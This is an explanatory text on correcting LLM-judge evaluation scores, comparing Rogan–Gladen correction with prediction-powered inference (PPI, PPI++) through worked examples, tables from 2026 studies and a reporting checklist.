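A corrected score below 0% or above 100% is a sign that something has gone wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to adjust a judge's verdicts on whether recommended products exist. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected values were below 0%. Software that clips such values to 0% or 100% hides this warning, so evaluators should look at the corrected value before clipping.

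*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) got corrected values above 100% in 30 of 35 cases. Most of these impossible values probably arose because the study entered the share of verdicts that the judge got right into the formula, instead of the share of answers that the judge accepted. If a judge is right about 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, entering 80% gives a corrected value of exactly 100%, and entering anything higher gives more than 100%.

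Correction can also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often users preferred them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two replies. They split the votes at random 100 times, each time using 10% for calibration, and checked how often each method produced the right order.

| Judge | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
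|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's errors barely affected the ranking, so a correction estimated from a small calibration set mostly added noise. The correction helped when the calibration set was four times as large.

### Starting from the human verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human score and uses the judge to adjust it. People mark a random sample of the generator's answers, and the judge marks both the sample and the rest. A refined version called PPI++ calculates

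estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the sample).

Suppose people accept 124 of 200 sampled answers (62%). The judge accepts 136 of the same 200 (68%) and 66% of another 1,000. The judge scores the sample 2 points higher than the rest, so the human score is probably a little too high. With λ at 1, the estimate is 62 − 2 = 60%.

Plain PPI always sets λ to 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate least variable, so a weak judge gets less influence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value for yes-or-no verdicts. With m human-marked answers and n others, it is

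λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, λ is about 0.53 and the estimate is 61%. If the judge is useless, J is 0, so λ is 0 and the estimate is the human score. The Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by zero in that case.

### Which method needs fewer human verdicts

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a large random calibration sample, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. Rogan–Gladen uses the human verdicts only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though verdicts on a random sample also give a direct estimate of the share of answers that are right.

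The table applies the variance formulas to a generator with a true score of 60%. It gives the number of human-marked answers needed for a 95% interval of ±5 points, assuming the judge can mark unlimited answers. The Rogan–Gladen figures assume an even split between correct and wrong answers.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human marking alone | 370 | 370 |
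| Rogan–Gladen | 560 | 95 |
| PPI++ | 230 | 70 |

With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen needs more human marking than using no judge at all. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat human marking alone only when both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.9, it does so only for true scores between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they assessed this way was good enough on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

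The gains from PPI++ can be small too. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. But the standard formula would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 using only the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set. The judges, which had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision.

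In a more favourable test, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that PPI methods narrowed the interval obtained from 100 human labels by 16% to 20%, about as much as adding 40 to 55 labels would.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human verdicts is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The weaker judge in the table has a squared correlation of 0.39. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not run with fewer than 15 human labels, but a set that small would often contain only one or two wrong answers.

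### When the calibration answers are different

PPI++ needs human verdicts on a random sample of the answers being scored. Rogan–Gladen can use a calibration set with a different share of correct answers, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on that set as on the answers being scored.

For example, an evaluator may add wrong answers to a calibration set until they make up half of it. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of this set. It then accepts 78% of a large set of answers from a generator that is right 80% of the time.

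- Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 80%, which is correct.
- PPI gives 50 + (78 − 60) = 68%.
- PPI++ gives about 61%, because it stays closer to the human score of 50%.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true score at 50% and varied the share of correct calibration answers from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. An evaluator who knows how the calibration answers were chosen can also reweight them to match the original mix before using PPI++.

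The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates vary, for example with the length or language of the answers. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the answers into groups, such as short and long ones, and correcting each group separately. This works only if every group has enough human-marked answers.

PPI++ is the better choice when people can mark a random sample of answers from each generator. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the calibration set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the set being scored, as long as the judge is accurate and the answers in the two sets are otherwise similar.

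### Reusing one calibration set for several models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction can go badly wrong when an evaluator estimates the judge's error rates once and applies them to every generator. Reusing the rates is appealing because marking a new sample for each generator is expensive.

If two models share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

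corrected difference = (reported score of A − reported score of B) / J.

As long as J is positive, a shared correction can never change which model is ahead and only makes the gap larger. If the judge has put the models in the wrong order, the correction exaggerates the mistake.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two model judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether each model's reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler gave the judges neither the reference answer nor the letter of the model's answer. He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

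In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. It accepted 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's. The table shows the results of the shared correction, which used the error rates from Qwen's answers.

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
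| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Gemma was actually ahead by 5 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided this false precision, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and neither of its intervals contained the true difference. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave −21.8 points, which was also wrong and falsely precise.

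The difference between the two values of J was a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, a difference that could have been chance. Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ with the same number of labels put Gemma 0.9 points behind, and its interval included the true difference.

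The difference between raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large gave the two models 72% and 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. It overstated both scores by about 39 points, so the reported gap was almost exactly right.

These judges had no reference answer, and most had a low J. A judge that compares answers with a reference will usually do better, but shared calibration still isn't safe. The judges in the French medical test had a reference, and their error rates still differed widely between generators.

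Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share calibration data, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially when the models are close. This check requires human verdicts on each model's answers, so sharing saves less labour than intended.

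### The limit for the strongest models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it marks, any unbiased correction based on its verdicts and a random sample of human ones can at most double the effective number of human verdicts. An evaluator who would need 400 human-marked answers without a judge still needs at least 200 with such a judge, however many answers it marks.

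The reason is that a strong generator makes few mistakes for the judge to find. If a generator is right 95% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, about half of the answers it rejects are correct. The best possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones:

greatest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 under their condition, which gives the factor of two. In their MMLU experiments, which used each judge's own answers as the answer key, the gain stayed below two, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

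This limit may not apply to a judge that has a reference answer. Whether it applies depends on how accurately the judge marks compared with how accurately the generator answers, and Dorner and colleagues note that larger gains are possible when marking is much easier than answering. On a hard benchmark, for example, a generator may solve 60% of the problems while a judge with the reference marks 99% of the answers correctly. The table gives the greatest gain for several such combinations.

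| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Generator right 60% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

The benefit of a reference is therefore largest on benchmarks where the strongest models still make many mistakes. As a model approaches a perfect score, even a very accurate judge saves little human work, but there are also fewer rejections to check. If a generator is right 99% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 would reject only about 20 of every 1,000 answers. People can read all 20, along with a random sample of the accepted answers. The limit assumes that people mark a purely random sample, so it doesn't directly cover this approach.

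Wrong references make the factor-of-two limit apply at a lower generator accuracy. If 10% of the references are wrong and the generator matches none of them, the limit applies once the generator is right more than about 91% of the time, because even a perfect matcher is then less accurate than the generator.

Correction only removes these errors if the human markers check the facts instead of relying on the same faulty references.

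### What to report

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any basic statistics. A high agreement figure doesn't make up for missing statistics. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

If J is low or the calibration set is small, the evaluator should weaken the claim, as Fiedler advises, and not choose the method that gives the most favorable number. Reporting the human score on a random sample, with its interval, is a sound alternative.

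A reader can check a score from a model judge if the report includes the following:

1. The judge's exact name and version, the date, its settings (such as reasoning effort) and the number of times it marked each answer.
2. The full prompt, what the judge saw of the question, reference and reply, and the code that extracted the verdict.
3. The marking rules, with examples of borderline cases, and how they treat partial answers, refusals and unreadable verdicts. The version of the reference answers belongs here too.
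4. The number of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set, how the evaluator chose them, who marked them and how often the markers agreed. The report should also state whether several generators share the set.
5. Sensitivity, specificity and J for each generator, language and field, with confidence intervals. Five generators in ten languages make 50 groups, so few evaluators can check them all. They should name the groups they did not check.
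6. The uncorrected score, the corrected score with its 95% interval, and the method of correction. For the example in this section, that would be 66% uncorrected and 60% corrected by Rogan–Gladen, with an interval from 50% to 70%. The report should state whether the interval covers the choice of questions, the calibration set and repeated runs of the judge.
7. For a comparison between models, the difference with its own interval. If the models answered the same questions, the calculation should compare them question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.
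8. Every answer with the judge's verdict and any human verdicts, so that other researchers can mark the same answers with a different judge. If publishing the answers would reveal a private test, the evaluator can release the verdicts with question numbers and give the answers to researchers on request.
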